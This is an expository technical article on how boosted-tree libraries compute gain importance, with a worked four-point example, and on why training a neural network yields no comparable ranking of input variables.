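# Gain importance in boosted trees and the search for an equivalent in neural networks

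## Boosted trees, neural networks and the meaning of importance

An importance score measures how much one variable contributes to a predictive model. A hospital that predicts heart disease from age, blood tests and type of chest pain may want to know which of these its predictions depend on, and a geneticist with thousands of candidate genes may want to know which to study first. Boosted trees, a standard method for data in tables, produce these scores as a by-product of training. The model consists of many small decision trees, and each step in building a tree splits the data by one variable. The software records how much each split lowers the model's error. A variable's gain importance is the sum of these reductions over all the splits that use it.

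Training a neural network does not produce an importance ranking as a by-product. People who use both kinds of model disagree about whether this is a real loss and whether the tree ranking deserves the trust it gets. The dispute matters in practice because networks now often predict better than boosted trees on tables, and an analyst who switches to a network for accuracy gives up the ranking. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks 37 methods on 51 datasets. TabFM, a pretrained neural network, had an average rank of 4.31 at its default settings, while LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree library, had an average rank of 15.66 even after tuning and combining several models.

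### Tables, trees and networks

*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses a table of records from 270 patients, with one row per patient. Thirteen columns hold the inputs, including age, the type of chest pain and the result of a thallium stress test, and another column holds the target, which is whether the patient has heart disease. Much of the literature calls inputs "features", a term that appears in the names of many methods. A model is a rule that turns a row of inputs into a prediction. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the targets, for instance as the average squared difference, and training searches for a rule that makes the loss small.

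A decision tree makes its predictions by sorting rows into groups. In the heart data, 44% of all patients are ill. Without any other information, the best prediction is 0.44 for everyone, which gives an average squared error of about 0.25. The tree's first split separates patients with a normal thallium test, of whom 22% are ill, from the rest, of whom 74% are ill. Predicting 0.22 for the first group and 0.74 for the second lowers the error to about 0.18. This reduction of roughly 0.07 is the split gain. To find the split, the algorithm tries every input and every possible cut point and keeps the pair that leaves the smallest loss. It then repeats the search inside each group. Among patients with an abnormal test, the next split is on the number of major blood vessels visible under X-ray. Because the search looks only one step ahead, it can miss a split that seems useless at first but would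 make a very good split possible afterwards.

A single tree is easy to read but predicts rather poorly, and its shape can change a lot from one sample of patients to another. Boosting combines many small trees and trains each one on the error left by the earlier trees. Suppose the target is blood pressure, a patient's true value is 150 and the trees so far predict 138. The next tree trains on the leftover 12. If it predicts 8 for this patient, the total rises to 146, leaving 4 for the tree after that. In practice, only a fraction of each tree's prediction is added, which slows the process down but usually improves predictions on new data. For losses other than squared error, the slope of the loss replaces the leftover. *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, part of the documentation for XGBoost, one of the main boosted-tree libraries, describes the same procedure. XGBoost keeps the existing trees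 fixed, adds one tree at a time, and chooses each split by a gain formula that weighs the fall in loss against a penalty for complexity.

Wright and colleagues also train a neural network on the heart data. They first recode the 13 inputs as 22 columns, because an input with several categories, such as type of chest pain, takes one column per category. The first layer computes 64 different weighted sums of the 22 columns, adds a constant to each and replaces every negative result with zero. Without that last step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The second layer does the same to the 64 results and produces 32, and the final layer turns these into one probability of disease. The network has 3,585 adjustable weights and constants.

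Gradient descent sets them. For each of the 3,585 numbers the software computes the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would change if this one number rose slightly. It then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

It repeats this with 32 patients at a time, for up to 50 passes through the data.

Each split in a boosted tree uses one input, and the algorithm computes how much the split reduces the loss in order to choose it, so the reduction can be credited to that input. A gradient step in a neural network changes thousands of parameters at once, and from the second layer onward every sum already mixes all the inputs. Training the network also reduces the loss, but the training process does not divide that reduction among the inputs.

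### Three distinctions

"Importance" can refer to several quantities, and users do not always choose among them with care. Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners in industry and science to pick an explanation method and say why. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024), the practitioners mostly relied on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their intuition.

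**Global importance and local attribution.** *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) distinguishes global methods, which give an input such as age one score for the whole model and dataset, from local methods, which give it a separate score for each patient. The best-known local method is SHAP, which divides one prediction among the inputs using Shapley values. These come from game theory and give each input its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Analysts often average the absolute values of local scores to get a global one. Without absolute values, an input that raises the prediction for old patients and lowers it for young ones could average to about zero.

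Under some reasonable definitions of importance, an input's global score is generally not the average of its local scores. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) takes as an axiom that the two must be equal. The axiom is intuitive, since it would be odd if age were crucial to a model of loan repayment in general and irrelevant to every single borrower. But the paper proves that the axiom conflicts with an existing definition, which credits each input with the largest contribution it makes to any set of other inputs, because the maximum of an average is generally not the average of the maxima. Gain importance is global and gives no score for an individual patient.

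A feature's importance to a fitted model can differ from its importance in the world. An engineer checking a credit model wants to know what that model relies on, while a scientist ranking genes uses a model only to learn about the disease. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) calls these the model scenario and the natural scenario, and warns that a score suited to one may not suit the other. Harel and colleagues give the example of a table that lists height in both centimeters and inches. If a model uses only one of these columns, a correct account of the model gives the other a score of zero, even though both carry the same information.

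Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, add a third quantity and make the relation exact. They distinguish the importance of an input in the population, its importance to the fitted models, and the estimate of the latter that an analyst computes from a limited sample. The gap between the population value and the estimate is then the sum of two errors:

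population importance − estimate = (population importance − fitted importance) + (fitted importance − estimate)

A straight-line model misrepresents a curved relationship, and more evaluation data does not correct this error. The extra data only reduces the uncertainty in the importance score, so an analyst can have a precise score that describes the model accurately but is a poor guide to the real relationship.

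There are also several different questions to ask about the world. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may ask which of them are associated with the disease at all, whether a particular one is still necessary once all the others are known, or whether some chosen set of others could replace it. An input can pass one of these tests and fail another, and no single score covers more than one of them.

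An importance score can measure how much an input improves a model's predictions or only how much it changes them. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) reports both for the same models. It measures improvement with permutation importance, the rise in loss after shuffling one input's values among the rows, and change with SHAP.

Output-based and loss-based measures of importance can give conflicting results. A model might add 1 to its prediction for patients with an even record number and subtract 1 for the others, even though record numbers are unrelated to the target. An output-based measure gives the record number an importance of 1, the same as a real risk factor that moves the prediction equally far. But using the record number raises the average squared error on new patients by 1, so a loss-based measure gives it a negative importance.

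*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that loss-based scores require known targets, while the average absolute SHAP value does not. SAGE also needs targets, because it applies Shapley values to a model's reduction in loss instead of to its predictions. Gain importance is also loss-based, but it uses the loss on the trees' training rows.

Two global scores in units of loss can still rank the same inputs differently. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many trees grown on random resamples of the data, on 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 inputs. They ranked the inputs by shuffling each in turn, and again by leaving each out and retraining. Both rankings put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six, but in a different order. Shuffling tests the trained forest, while leaving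 an input out compares that forest with a new one, which can make up for the missing input with the others.

### What gain importance offers

Four properties make gain importance attractive, and a neural counterpart would have to match them.

Gain requires no computation beyond training. Klimaszewski, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of machine learning classifiers for event-by-event background rejection*, trained boosted trees and a neural network to sort the photon pairs that a medical scanner detects, and they describe XGBoost's gain as "essentially free to compute". For the network they had to use shuffling, which they call computationally intensive. *Integrative Experiments* shuffles each input 30 times to see how much the result varies. For a table with 13 inputs, that means 390 extra passes over the validation data, which is trivial for a small model but takes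 a lot of computation for a large one.

Gain importance is also in units of loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) defines a variable's importance in tree models by how much prediction error, or the impurity of the groups, falls when a split uses it. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), which introduced SAGE, however, counts Gini importance, a close relative of gain for classification trees, among the heuristics that "do not directly relate to the predictive power" of an input. Both statements can be true. Each split lowers the loss by the recorded amount, but it does so on training rows and at one moment in the model's construction, whereas predictive power concerns the finished model and new rows.

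Each split uses exactly one input, so the total gains of all inputs sum to the total gain of all splits. This is a form of completeness, the property that the scores together account for the whole quantity being explained. The R manual of XGBoost therefore describes each input's gain as a fraction, where 0.30 means that splits on that input produced 30% of the total gain. Klimaszewski and colleagues instead use the average gain per split, which some software also offers. These averages lack completeness because they do not generally sum to the total gain.

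Finally, gain importance gives one number per named variable. Lecture slides on SLDS LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning* present this as the main convenience of importance scores over plots, which require one picture for each input. A doctor knows what age and cholesterol are, but the 64 sums in the first layer of the heart-disease network have no names, so a list of their contributions would mean little to the doctor even if it were exact. When recoding spreads one input over several columns, as with chest pain, the analyst can add the columns' gains together because gain is additive.

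Researchers disagree about how much neural network users lose by not having gain importance. *Signature-based identification of volatility models from path geometry* (2026) counts the lack of a direct importance measure as a disadvantage of the network it tested. Others consider the tree ranking unreliable. Scikit-learn's documentation page *Permutation feature importance* warns that when a model overfits its training data, tree-based importance can rank highly inputs that fail to predict unseen data. A third view is that the gap hardly matters because measures such as shuffling or SAGE work with any model; Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave split gain out of their comparison because it does not apply to every model they test. A fourth is that networks have measures of their own. *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default* (2026), a study of borrowers, computes importance from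 a network's connection weights and reports it alongside the scores from boosted trees. These views can overlap. Klimaszewski and colleagues agree that only the trees have a built-in importance measure, yet they prefer shuffling even for the trees. In their data, XGBoost's gain ranked the summed energy of the two photons first, whereas shuffling, on simulated scans of a human body, favored the difference in arrival time and the attenuation along the photons' path.

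## How boosted trees compute gain importance

Scoring inputs by the splits that use them is older than boosting. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone proposed it for single trees in their 1984 book on classification and regression trees. Their measure credited each split's reduction in squared error to the input used in that split, so an input that the tree never split on scored zero.

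A single tree gives zero importance to any input it never splits on, which can be misleading. If two blood tests measure almost the same thing, the tree picks whichever does slightly better at each step. A tree with only five splits may never use the other test, even though it predicts nearly as well. Breiman and colleagues therefore also credited surrogate splits, which are splits on other inputs that sort the rows in almost the same way as the chosen one.

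*Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001), which introduced gradient boosting, extended the measure to many trees by averaging it across them. Friedman considered surrogate splits less essential in this setting because hundreds of trees give a masked input many more chances to appear in a split.

### Friedman's definition and its stand-in

Friedman starts from a definition of influence that does not mention trees. For a model F and an input x, it is

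influence of x = √( average of (∂F/∂x)² × variance of x )

∂F/∂x is the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how fast the prediction changes when x changes slightly. Squaring it keeps upward and downward slopes from canceling. Multiplying by the variance makes the result independent of the units of x. If a table gives height in millimeters instead of meters, the slope becomes a thousand times smaller and the spread of the values a thousand times larger, so the product stays the same.

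A tree's prediction is flat inside each leaf and jumps at the cut points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps. Friedman needed a substitute and took the measure for single trees, treating it as the square of the influence:

squared influence of x in one tree = sum of the improvements in squared error from all splits on x

squared influence of x in the model = average of this sum over all trees

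Taking the square root at the end gives the score the same units as the gradient definition. Breiman and colleagues had used the sum without a root. Friedman writes that the motivation for the substitute is "based purely on heuristic arguments", so no theorem connects the two quantities in general. A neural network does have input gradients, so the gradient definition applies to it directly.

Friedman partially justified the substitute by testing it on a function whose true influences are known. The target was a weighted sum of ten uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, plus noise as strong as the signal. The weights were −1, 2, −3 and so on up to 10. The gradient definition gives each input an influence proportional to the absolute value of its weight, so if the strongest input scores 100, the others should score 90, 80 and so on down to 10. Over ten random samples, the average scores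 were 100, 90.3, 80.0, 69.8, 62.1, 51.7, 40.3, 31.3, 22.2 and 13.0, and the ranking was correct in every sample.

This was an easy test because the inputs were uncorrelated and did not interact, and the scores varied by only two to four points between samples while their true values were ten points apart. The errors were small but mostly in the same direction, with the weakest input scoring 13.0 instead of 10, probably because even a split on pure noise slightly improves the fit to the training rows. Much of the criticism of gain importance starts from this effect.

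### The split gain formula

Modern libraries compute the improvement with a formula that works for many losses. Chen and Guestrin (2016) derive it in *XGBoost* from a quadratic approximation of the loss, an approach they trace to earlier work by Friedman and colleagues.

For each training row, let g be the slope of its loss with respect to its current prediction and h the curvature, which is how fast that slope itself changes. If a new tree adds a small amount w to the prediction, the row's loss changes by about

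g·w + ½·h·w²

All rows in one leaf receive the same w. Let G be the sum of their g values and H the sum of their h values. XGBoost also adds a penalty of ½·λ·w², which discourages large leaf values, and a fixed charge γ for every leaf. Apart from that charge, the leaf changes the total by

G·w + ½·(H + λ)·w²

This is a parabola in w, and its lowest point gives the best leaf value:

w = −G / (H + λ)

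At that value the total falls by ½·G²/(H + λ), which serves as the leaf's score. A split replaces one leaf with two, so its gain is the scores of the two children minus the score of the parent, less the charge for the additional leaf:

split gain = ½ · [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ

L and R stand for the left and right child, and G and H without a letter belong to the parent.

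For squared error the formula has a simple meaning. If the loss is half the squared error, g is the prediction minus the target and h is 1. Then H counts the rows in the leaf, and the best leaf value without a penalty is the average leftover error. With λ and γ at zero and the factor ½ left out, the gain becomes

split gain = (n_L · n_R / n) × (difference between the children's average leftovers)²

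where n is the number of rows in the parent and n_L and n_R are the numbers in the children. Both the size of the gap and the balance of the split matter. If the averages differ by 10, a split that divides 100 patients evenly gains 2,500, while one that separates a single patient from the other 99 gains only 99. An input that identifies a rare but very ill group can therefore have a low gain importance although it matters a great deal to the patients in that group.

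Training already computes these numbers when it searches for the best split. Chen and Guestrin's Algorithm 1 sorts the rows by one input and scores every cut point in a single pass, moving each row's g and h from the right side to the left as it goes. If some rows have no value for the input, XGBoost tries sending them left and then right, and keeps the better direction. An input's gain can therefore include information from missing values. For example, a missing test result may mean that a doctor saw no reason to order the test.

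Scaling conventions differ, but a constant factor doesn't change the ranking or the shares. Algorithm 1 omits the ½ in Chen and Guestrin's formula. In *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023) divide by twice the number of training rows, which gives the reduction per row. They note that gain importance is also called "mean decrease in impurity".

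Friedman's 2001 algorithm differs more substantially, because it fits each tree by least squares to the negative slopes of the loss and records the improvement in that fit. For squared error the negative slopes are the residuals themselves, so the two approaches agree. For absolute error the slopes are only plus or minus one, so underestimating a patient's blood pressure by 50 counts the same as underestimating it by 1. The recorded improvement then reflects how well a split separates predictions that are too low from those that are too high, and it is no longer in units of the loss.

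### An example with four points

The calculation fits on one page for a table with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and the target y = 10a + 4b.

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 |

Without a split, the best prediction is the average, 7. The errors are 7, 3, 3 and 7, and their squares sum to 49 + 9 + 9 + 49 = 116.

A split on a puts targets 0 and 4 on one side, with an average of 2, and 10 and 14 on the other, with an average of 12. Each target is 2 away from its side's average, so the squared errors sum to 16 and the gain is 100. The G and H formula gives the same gain. With a starting prediction of 7, the rows with a = 0 have slopes of 7 and 3, so G = 10, H = 2 and G²/H = 50. The rows with a = 1 also score 50, and the parent scores zero because its slopes cancel. A split on b here would gain only 16, so the tree splits on a.

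Each half then splits on b. The rows with targets 0 and 4 go from being off by 2 to being exactly right, for a gain of 8, and the rows with targets 10 and 14 add another 8. The error is now zero, and the three gains account for all of it:

100 + 8 + 8 = 116

Feature a gets 100 of the total gain of 116, or 86%, and feature b gets 16, or 14%. The square roots of these gains, 10 and 4, are the coefficients in the formula for y.

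Friedman's gradient definition gives the same answer. The slope of y with respect to a is 10, and each input is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its variance is 0.25. The squared influence of a is therefore 100 × 0.25 = 25, and that of b is 16 × 0.25 = 4. These equal the total gains per row, 100/4 = 25 and 16/4 = 4. Gain matches the gradient definition exactly in this example because the target is additive and the inputs are uncorrelated.

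The square root makes the differences between features look smaller. On Friedman's scale, 10 and 4 are 71% and 29% of the total, so b's share is about twice what it would be under total gain, although a ranks first on both. Only the values without the root add up to the reduction in loss.

### Where the sum is only approximate

In the example, the gains add up to the whole reduction in the training loss, but in a real boosted model they usually do not, mainly because of the learning rate. Chen and Guestrin describe XGBoost as scaling down the leaf values after it builds each tree, so the recorded gains are calculated for the full leaf values rather than the smaller ones the model uses.

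For squared error without penalties, the size of the discrepancy is easy to work out. Take a leaf with n rows whose average leftover is m. A full step would lower the squared error by n·m². If the model takes only a fraction r of the step, an average leftover of (1 − r)·m remains, and the error falls by

n·m² − n·(1 − r)²·m² = r(2 − r) · n·m²

The actual reduction is therefore r(2 − r) times the gain. At r = 0.1, the default in LightGBM, the factor is 0.19. The first tree in the example records gains of 116 but lowers the error by only about 22, from 116 to 94. Every leftover is now 90% of its former size, so the second tree makes the same splits and records gains of 94. After many trees the recorded gains sum to about 610, more than five times the initial error.

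Every gain is too large by the same factor, so the shares are still 86% for a (about 526 of the 610) and 14% for b (about 84). The factor matters if the learning rate changes during training, which LightGBM allows. At a rate of 0.01, the actual improvement is about 0.02 times the gain instead of 0.19 times, so a unit of gain in a late tree trained at that rate represents roughly a tenth of the improvement that it does in an early one. Inputs that appear mostly in late trees then receive too much credit.

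With a penalty on leaf values, gain measures how much a split reduces the sum of the squared error and the penalty, which is what XGBoost minimizes. With λ = 1, the split on a in the four-point table has a gain of 66.7 instead of 100. The penalty keeps the two predictions closer to the average, at 3.67 and 10.33, so the split lowers the squared error by 88.9. Subtracting the penalty of 22.2 on the same scale gives 66.7. The splits on b would each have a gain of −4.3, so the first tree doesn't use b. If the model takes full steps, the second tree then splits on b first. The effect is this strong only because the leaves hold one or two rows. In a leaf with a thousand rows, λ = 1 changes the score by about 0.1%.

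For losses other than squared error, the recorded gain also differs from the true drop in loss because the formula uses a quadratic approximation. Suppose a model gives each of 20 patients a 50% chance of illness, and ten of them are ill. A split puts nine ill patients and one healthy patient in one group and the remaining ten in another. Under log loss, the usual loss for probabilities, each patient's loss has a slope of plus or minus 0.5 and a curvature of 0.25. The formula gives a gain of 6.4, but the two new leaf values lower the loss by 6.98, so the recorded gain is about 8% too small.

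Finally, some of the reduction in loss may not come from any input. XGBoost lets users set the prediction from which training starts. If training on the four points starts at 0 instead of 7, the squared error starts at 312, and moving all predictions to the average removes 196 of it. The gains of the splits still sum to 116. This is reasonable, since the average carries no information about a or b, but it means the gains sum to the reduction from the splits, which is not always the total reduction.

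### What the libraries report

The word "importance" in a boosted-tree library can refer to several numbers. All of them can be computed from the tree in the example, which has one split on a and two on b:

| Measure | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 100 | 16 |
| Average gain per split | 100 | 8 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 |
| Total cover | 4 | 4 |
| Average cover per split | 4 | 2 |

Cover is the number of training rows that reach a split, at least for squared error. All four rows reach the split on a, and two rows reach each split on b.

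By number of splits, b is twice as important as a. Common interfaces in both XGBoost and LightGBM report this count instead of gain by default. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* gives "weight", its name for the number of splits, as the default for the function get_score. LightGBM's scikit-learn-style models also use the count unless the user sets the importance type to "gain". LightGBM's plotting function follows the setting of such a model and otherwise defaults to the count.

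Even "gain" has two meanings. In XGBoost's Python interface, it is the average gain per split, and the sum over splits is called "total_gain". In LightGBM, "gain" is the sum. XGBoost's R function, described in XGBoost's *Feature importance*, also uses the sum, so two XGBoost users can report different numbers under the same label. In the example, b has 14% of the total gain but only 7% of the sum of the features' average gains.

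Total gain and average gain can rank inputs differently. Suppose age appears in ten splits with a gain of 10 each, and a rare genetic marker appears in one split with a gain of 30. Age leads by total gain, 100 to 30, while the marker leads by average gain, 30 to 10. Average gain measures only how useful a typical split on the input was, so it penalizes inputs that provide small gains over many splits.

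Average gain can also change with the order of splits even when total gain does not. XGBoost can restrict each split to a random subset of the inputs. If the subset for the first split in the example leaves out a, the tree splits on b first for a gain of 16 and then on a twice for 50 each. The totals are still 100 for a and 16 for b, but the averages change from 100 and 8 to 50 and 16. Total gain stays the same here because the effects of a and b add, which is not true of every target.

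XGBoost's models also have a feature_importances_ attribute, which the current Python reference describes without naming the default importance type. The source code of an XGBoost release from some years ago sets the default to "gain", and *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*, a tutorial from the software company MLJAR, gives the same default. Setting the type explicitly is safest. The get_score method leaves out inputs that no split uses instead of giving them a zero, which can confuse a comparison between two models.

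When the target has several classes, boosting often builds a separate sequence of trees for each one. Friedman computed each input's importance for each class from that class's trees, then averaged over the classes. He noted that the separate scores can be more informative, since different inputs may identify different classes. XGBoost's R importance function can compute these separate scores through a setting that restricts the calculation to chosen trees.

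CatBoost, another widely used library, departs furthest from split gain. According to CatBoost's *Feature importance*, the default for everything except ranking tasks is a measure called PredictionValuesChange. It compares pairs of leaves that lie on opposite sides of a split on the input. For leaf values v₁ and v₂ with c₁ and c₂ rows, and a weighted average v̄ of the two, each pair contributes

c₁·(v₁ − v̄)² + c₂·(v₂ − v̄)²

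The tree in the example has leaf values of −7, −3, 3 and 7 relative to the starting prediction. For a, the pairs are −7 with 3 and −3 with 7, and each contributes 50. For b, the pairs are −7 with −3 and 3 with 7, and each contributes 8. Scaling the totals to sum to 100 gives 86.2 for a and 13.8 for b, the same as for gain.

They agree because the tree fits the target perfectly and the two effects add. The formula uses leaf values and row counts but no targets, so, unlike gain, it is an output-based measure. CatBoost's documentation warns that in ranking tasks the formula can give high scores to inputs that have little effect on ranking quality. If the model combines several inputs into one, CatBoost divides the combination's score equally among them.

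CatBoost's default for ranking tasks is LossFunctionChange, which estimates how much worse the loss would be without the input. Retraining would take a lot of computation, so CatBoost approximates the model without the input by removing it from the existing trees and replacing the affected leaf values with weighted averages. The result can be negative. On the four points, removing a raises the summed squared error from 0 to 100 and removing b raises it to 16, as with total gain. If the loss is root mean squared error instead, the same removals raise it by 5 and 2, so b's share rises from 14% to 29%.

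For its classic boosted trees, scikit-learn uses total gain, scaled to sum to 1. Its example for boosted regression labels these scores "MDI", for mean decrease in impurity, and plots them next to permutation importance computed on test data. In a message to scikit-learn's mailing list titled *impurity criterion in gradient boosted regression trees*, Lyashevska (2017) reported that scikit-learn and the R package gbm produced fairly similar models but rather distinct importance plots. Lyashevska traced gbm's scores to Friedman's formulas and scikit-learn's to a weighted reduction in the impurity of each node, but did not establish what caused the difference.

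## The view that trees explain themselves and neural networks do not

Many people who use boosted trees regard the importance ranking as part of the model and see a network's lack of one as a defect. This view starts from the single tree. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, explains that many computer scientists call small trees interpretable because each prediction follows from a short series of yes-or-no questions, like those a doctor uses to sort patients, and the reader can ignore any input that the tree never splits on. Räz notes that the relation between a deep network's parameters and its output is not straightforward. Ye and Wang (2023), in *Neural Network Interpretability*, similarly write that a tree's way of processing data can be "more or less directly read off" the trained model, while networks are less obviously interpretable.

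Users often extend this view to boosted trees. *Particle Identification Studies using a Highly Granular Crystal Electromagnetic Calorimeter* (2026) says that particle physicists often choose them because they are "typically interpretable and robust". *Identification of Key Features Pivotal to the Characteristics and Functions*, a study of gut bacteria, uses gain importance to help show the "driving factors behind the decision" of a LightGBM model.

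Greenwell and Boehmke (2020), in *Variable Importance Plots*, call trees probably the "most natural" case of a model with its own importance measure, and they test the idea on simulated data in which only five of the ten inputs affected the target. XGBoost's gain ranked those five first and gave the other five less than 3% of the total combined. Two of the useful inputs had linear effects with coefficients of 10 and 5. Gain grows with the square of an effect, so the first should score about four times as high as the second, and it scored 4.5 times as high. The inputs were independent, as in Friedman's own test.

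A boosted model may also leave some inputs unused. In contrast, gradient descent rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so in a typical neural network every input affects the predictions at least slightly.

### What analysts do with the list

The importance tables in XGBoost come from a tax lawyer who worked on the audits of very large companies. The job was to find odd entries in a company's accounts and reconcile them with its tax declarations. Finding the entries was easy, but explaining them was harder because controllers and tax inspectors wanted to know which variables had made the model flag an entry.

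The developer advised audit teams on how to follow up on the inputs that ranked high. If bookings on the last day of a quarter and round amounts ranked high, auditors should draw their first samples from such entries. If the supplier's country and a special VAT rule ranked high, they should request the invoices and customs documents for those purchases. If manual journal codes ranked high, they should test how the company approved such entries. Auditors should start with gain and use the number of splits and the cover as supporting evidence. If an input ranked high without a plausible tax explanation, they should check the data before drawing conclusions. An imperfect list is acceptable in an audit because a person examines the entries before anyone acts on them.

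Physicists use gain in a similar way. *Observation of W⁺W⁻γ production in pp collisions at √s = 13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) reports collisions at CERN that produce two W bosons and a photon. These made up only about a quarter of the selected events, and an XGBoost model of 120 trees helped separate them from the rest. The physicists considered only inputs that distinguished the two kinds of event well and that their simulations reproduced well. They kept the ten with the highest gain and published plots comparing simulation with real data for the top four. Their shares of the gain ran from 13% to 6% across the ten inputs, with three tied at 11%. Gain was therefore useful for choosing the ten inputs, but their order means little.

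*Topological analysis of scale-invariant spatial fluctuations in ultrarelativistic heavy-ion collisions* (2026) trains a neural network and XGBoost on data that describe each collision at a series of spatial scales. The network combines patterns across neighboring scales, while the trees treat each scale as a separate input. Gain therefore gives each scale a score, which was highest at scales between about 0.02 and 0.10. SHAP values peaked in the same range.

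Medical researchers use gain to shorten lists of candidate proteins. *Large-scale plasma proteomic profiling enhances prediction of heart failure among hypertensive individuals* ranked 101 proteins by their gain in a LightGBM model, then added them to a prediction model one at a time, from highest to lowest. Accuracy stopped improving after six. GDF15 and NT-proBNP had the highest gain, and doctors already use NT-proBNP as a marker of heart failure, which is some evidence that the ranking is sensible. *Plasma proteomics profiles predict the risk of future aortic aneurysm* used the same procedure and kept four proteins. Checking accuracy at each step helps avoid keeping useless proteins, but it doesn't test whether a different order would have given a shorter or better panel.

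### Why training a network gives no such list

The four-point table from the previous section, with target y = 10a + 4b, illustrates the difference. The tree splits on a first, and a gets credit for the whole reduction of 100.

A small network for the same table can have two hidden units. ReLU is the usual name for the operation that replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose the network starts as

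unit 1 = ReLU(a + b)

unit 2 = ReLU(2a + b)

prediction = unit 1 + unit 2

Its squared error is 134. One gradient step, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, lowers the squared error to 72 and changes all six weights:

| Weight | Before | After | Approximate share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to unit 1 | 1 | 1.16 | 7.7% |
| b to unit 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 3.6% |
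| a to unit 2 | 2 | 2.16 | 7.7% |
| b to unit 2 | 1 | 1.11 | 3.6% |
| unit 1 to prediction | 1 | 1.27 | 21.9% |
| unit 2 to prediction | 1 | 1.43 | 55.5% |

The last column estimates each weight's contribution to the reduction as the learning rate times its squared slope, which is approximately correct for a small step. More than three quarters of the reduction comes from the last two weights. These multiply the units' outputs, which already mix a and b, so the training procedure doesn't determine how to divide this part between the inputs. Crediting only the first four weights would give a 68% and b 32%, but would leave out most of the improvement.

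Even the first four weights do not measure a and b separately from the rest of the network. *TMVA*, the manual of a machine-learning toolkit for particle physicists, gives update formulas in which the slope of a first-layer weight includes the weight that leads out of the same unit. How far a's weight moves therefore depends on a weight that a shares with b. In the heart-disease network described earlier, only 1,408 of the 3,585 parameters connect a single input column to a unit, and the others are constants or belong to later layers.

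An analyst can rank a network's inputs after training, even though training leaves no record of their importance. Protopapas, Rader and Tanner, in *Interpretation of Prediction Models*, their slides for a Harvard data science course, call measuring importance in a network "not so easy". They suggest fitting a decision tree to the network's predictions and ask students what could go wrong. A small tree may imitate the network poorly, and then its ranking describes the tree and not the network. Fitting the tree also doesn't use the real targets, so an input that the network uses only to memorize noise can still rank high.

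### Why the size of the weights cannot rank inputs

A trained network has weights attached to each input, and ranking inputs by the size of these weights seems natural. For its networks, TMVA adds up the squares of the weights from an input to the first hidden layer, then multiplies by the square of the input's average value. The multiplication corrects for units of measurement, but it also gives a score of zero to any input that averages zero.

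A more basic problem is that networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. The following network fits the four-point table perfectly:

unit 1 = ReLU(3a + 2b)

unit 2 = ReLU(a + 2b)

prediction = 4 × unit 1 − 2 × unit 2

For a = 1 and b = 1, the units are 5 and 3 and the prediction is 20 − 6 = 14. Now double the weights going into unit 2 and halve the weight coming out of it:

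unit 2 = ReLU(2a + 4b)

prediction = 4 × unit 1 − 1 × unit 2

Doubling a positive sum doubles the unit's output, and a negative sum gives zero either way. The halved outgoing weight then cancels the doubling. The two networks make the same prediction for every possible a and b, including values outside the table, but the sizes of their first-layer weights rank the inputs differently:

| Sum of squared first-layer weights | a | b |
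|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9 + 1 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| After rescaling unit 2 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 4 + 16 = 20 |

a ranks first in the original network, and b ranks first after the change. Rescaling the two units by other amounts can move a's share of the total anywhere between 20% and 69% without changing the predictions. The heart-disease network has 64 units in its first layer, and an analyst could rescale each of them separately in this way.

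Training often penalizes large weights, which favors one scaling over the others. This makes the score less arbitrary, but the penalty sets each unit's scale without regard to how useful the inputs are. The cancellation is exact for ReLU but only approximate for the smooth functions in TMVA's networks, such as tanh, where it works best when the sums are small. The argument also applies only to scores that use incoming weights alone. Greenwell and Boehmke mention two older weight-based scores, Garson's and Olden's. Olden's multiplies incoming by outgoing weights, so rescaling a unit doesn't change the score.

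### Hundreds of trees are not readable either

The reply to this view is that networks do lack split gain, but boosted trees do not explain themselves either. Räz considers "small trees only" to be interpretable, and treats interpretability as a matter of degree that declines as a tree grows. According to TMVA's manual, "the advantage of the straightforward interpretation of the decision tree is lost" when boosting produces a forest of trees.

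Zhou (2026) illustrates this with baseball players' salaries in *Interpretability for Tree Ensembles*, a set of UCLA course notes with a section titled "The problem: ensembles are black boxes". A single tree might predict a high salary for anyone with more than 300 career runs and more than 200 career runs batted in. A forest of 500 trees predicts $842,000 for a player without giving a comparable rule.

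The size of these models supports the reply. A tree with four levels of splits, the maximum in the ATLAS model, can have 15 splits and 16 leaves, so 120 trees can have up to 1,800 splits and 1,920 leaf values. Each split needs an input and a cut point, so a full description of the model can take about 5,500 entries, more than the 3,585 parameters of the heart-disease network. Every prediction is a sum of 120 leaf values, which no physicist could usefully follow by hand. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* extends the argument to language, predicting that any model able to match GPT-4 after training on all human text would be hard to interpret, whatever its components.

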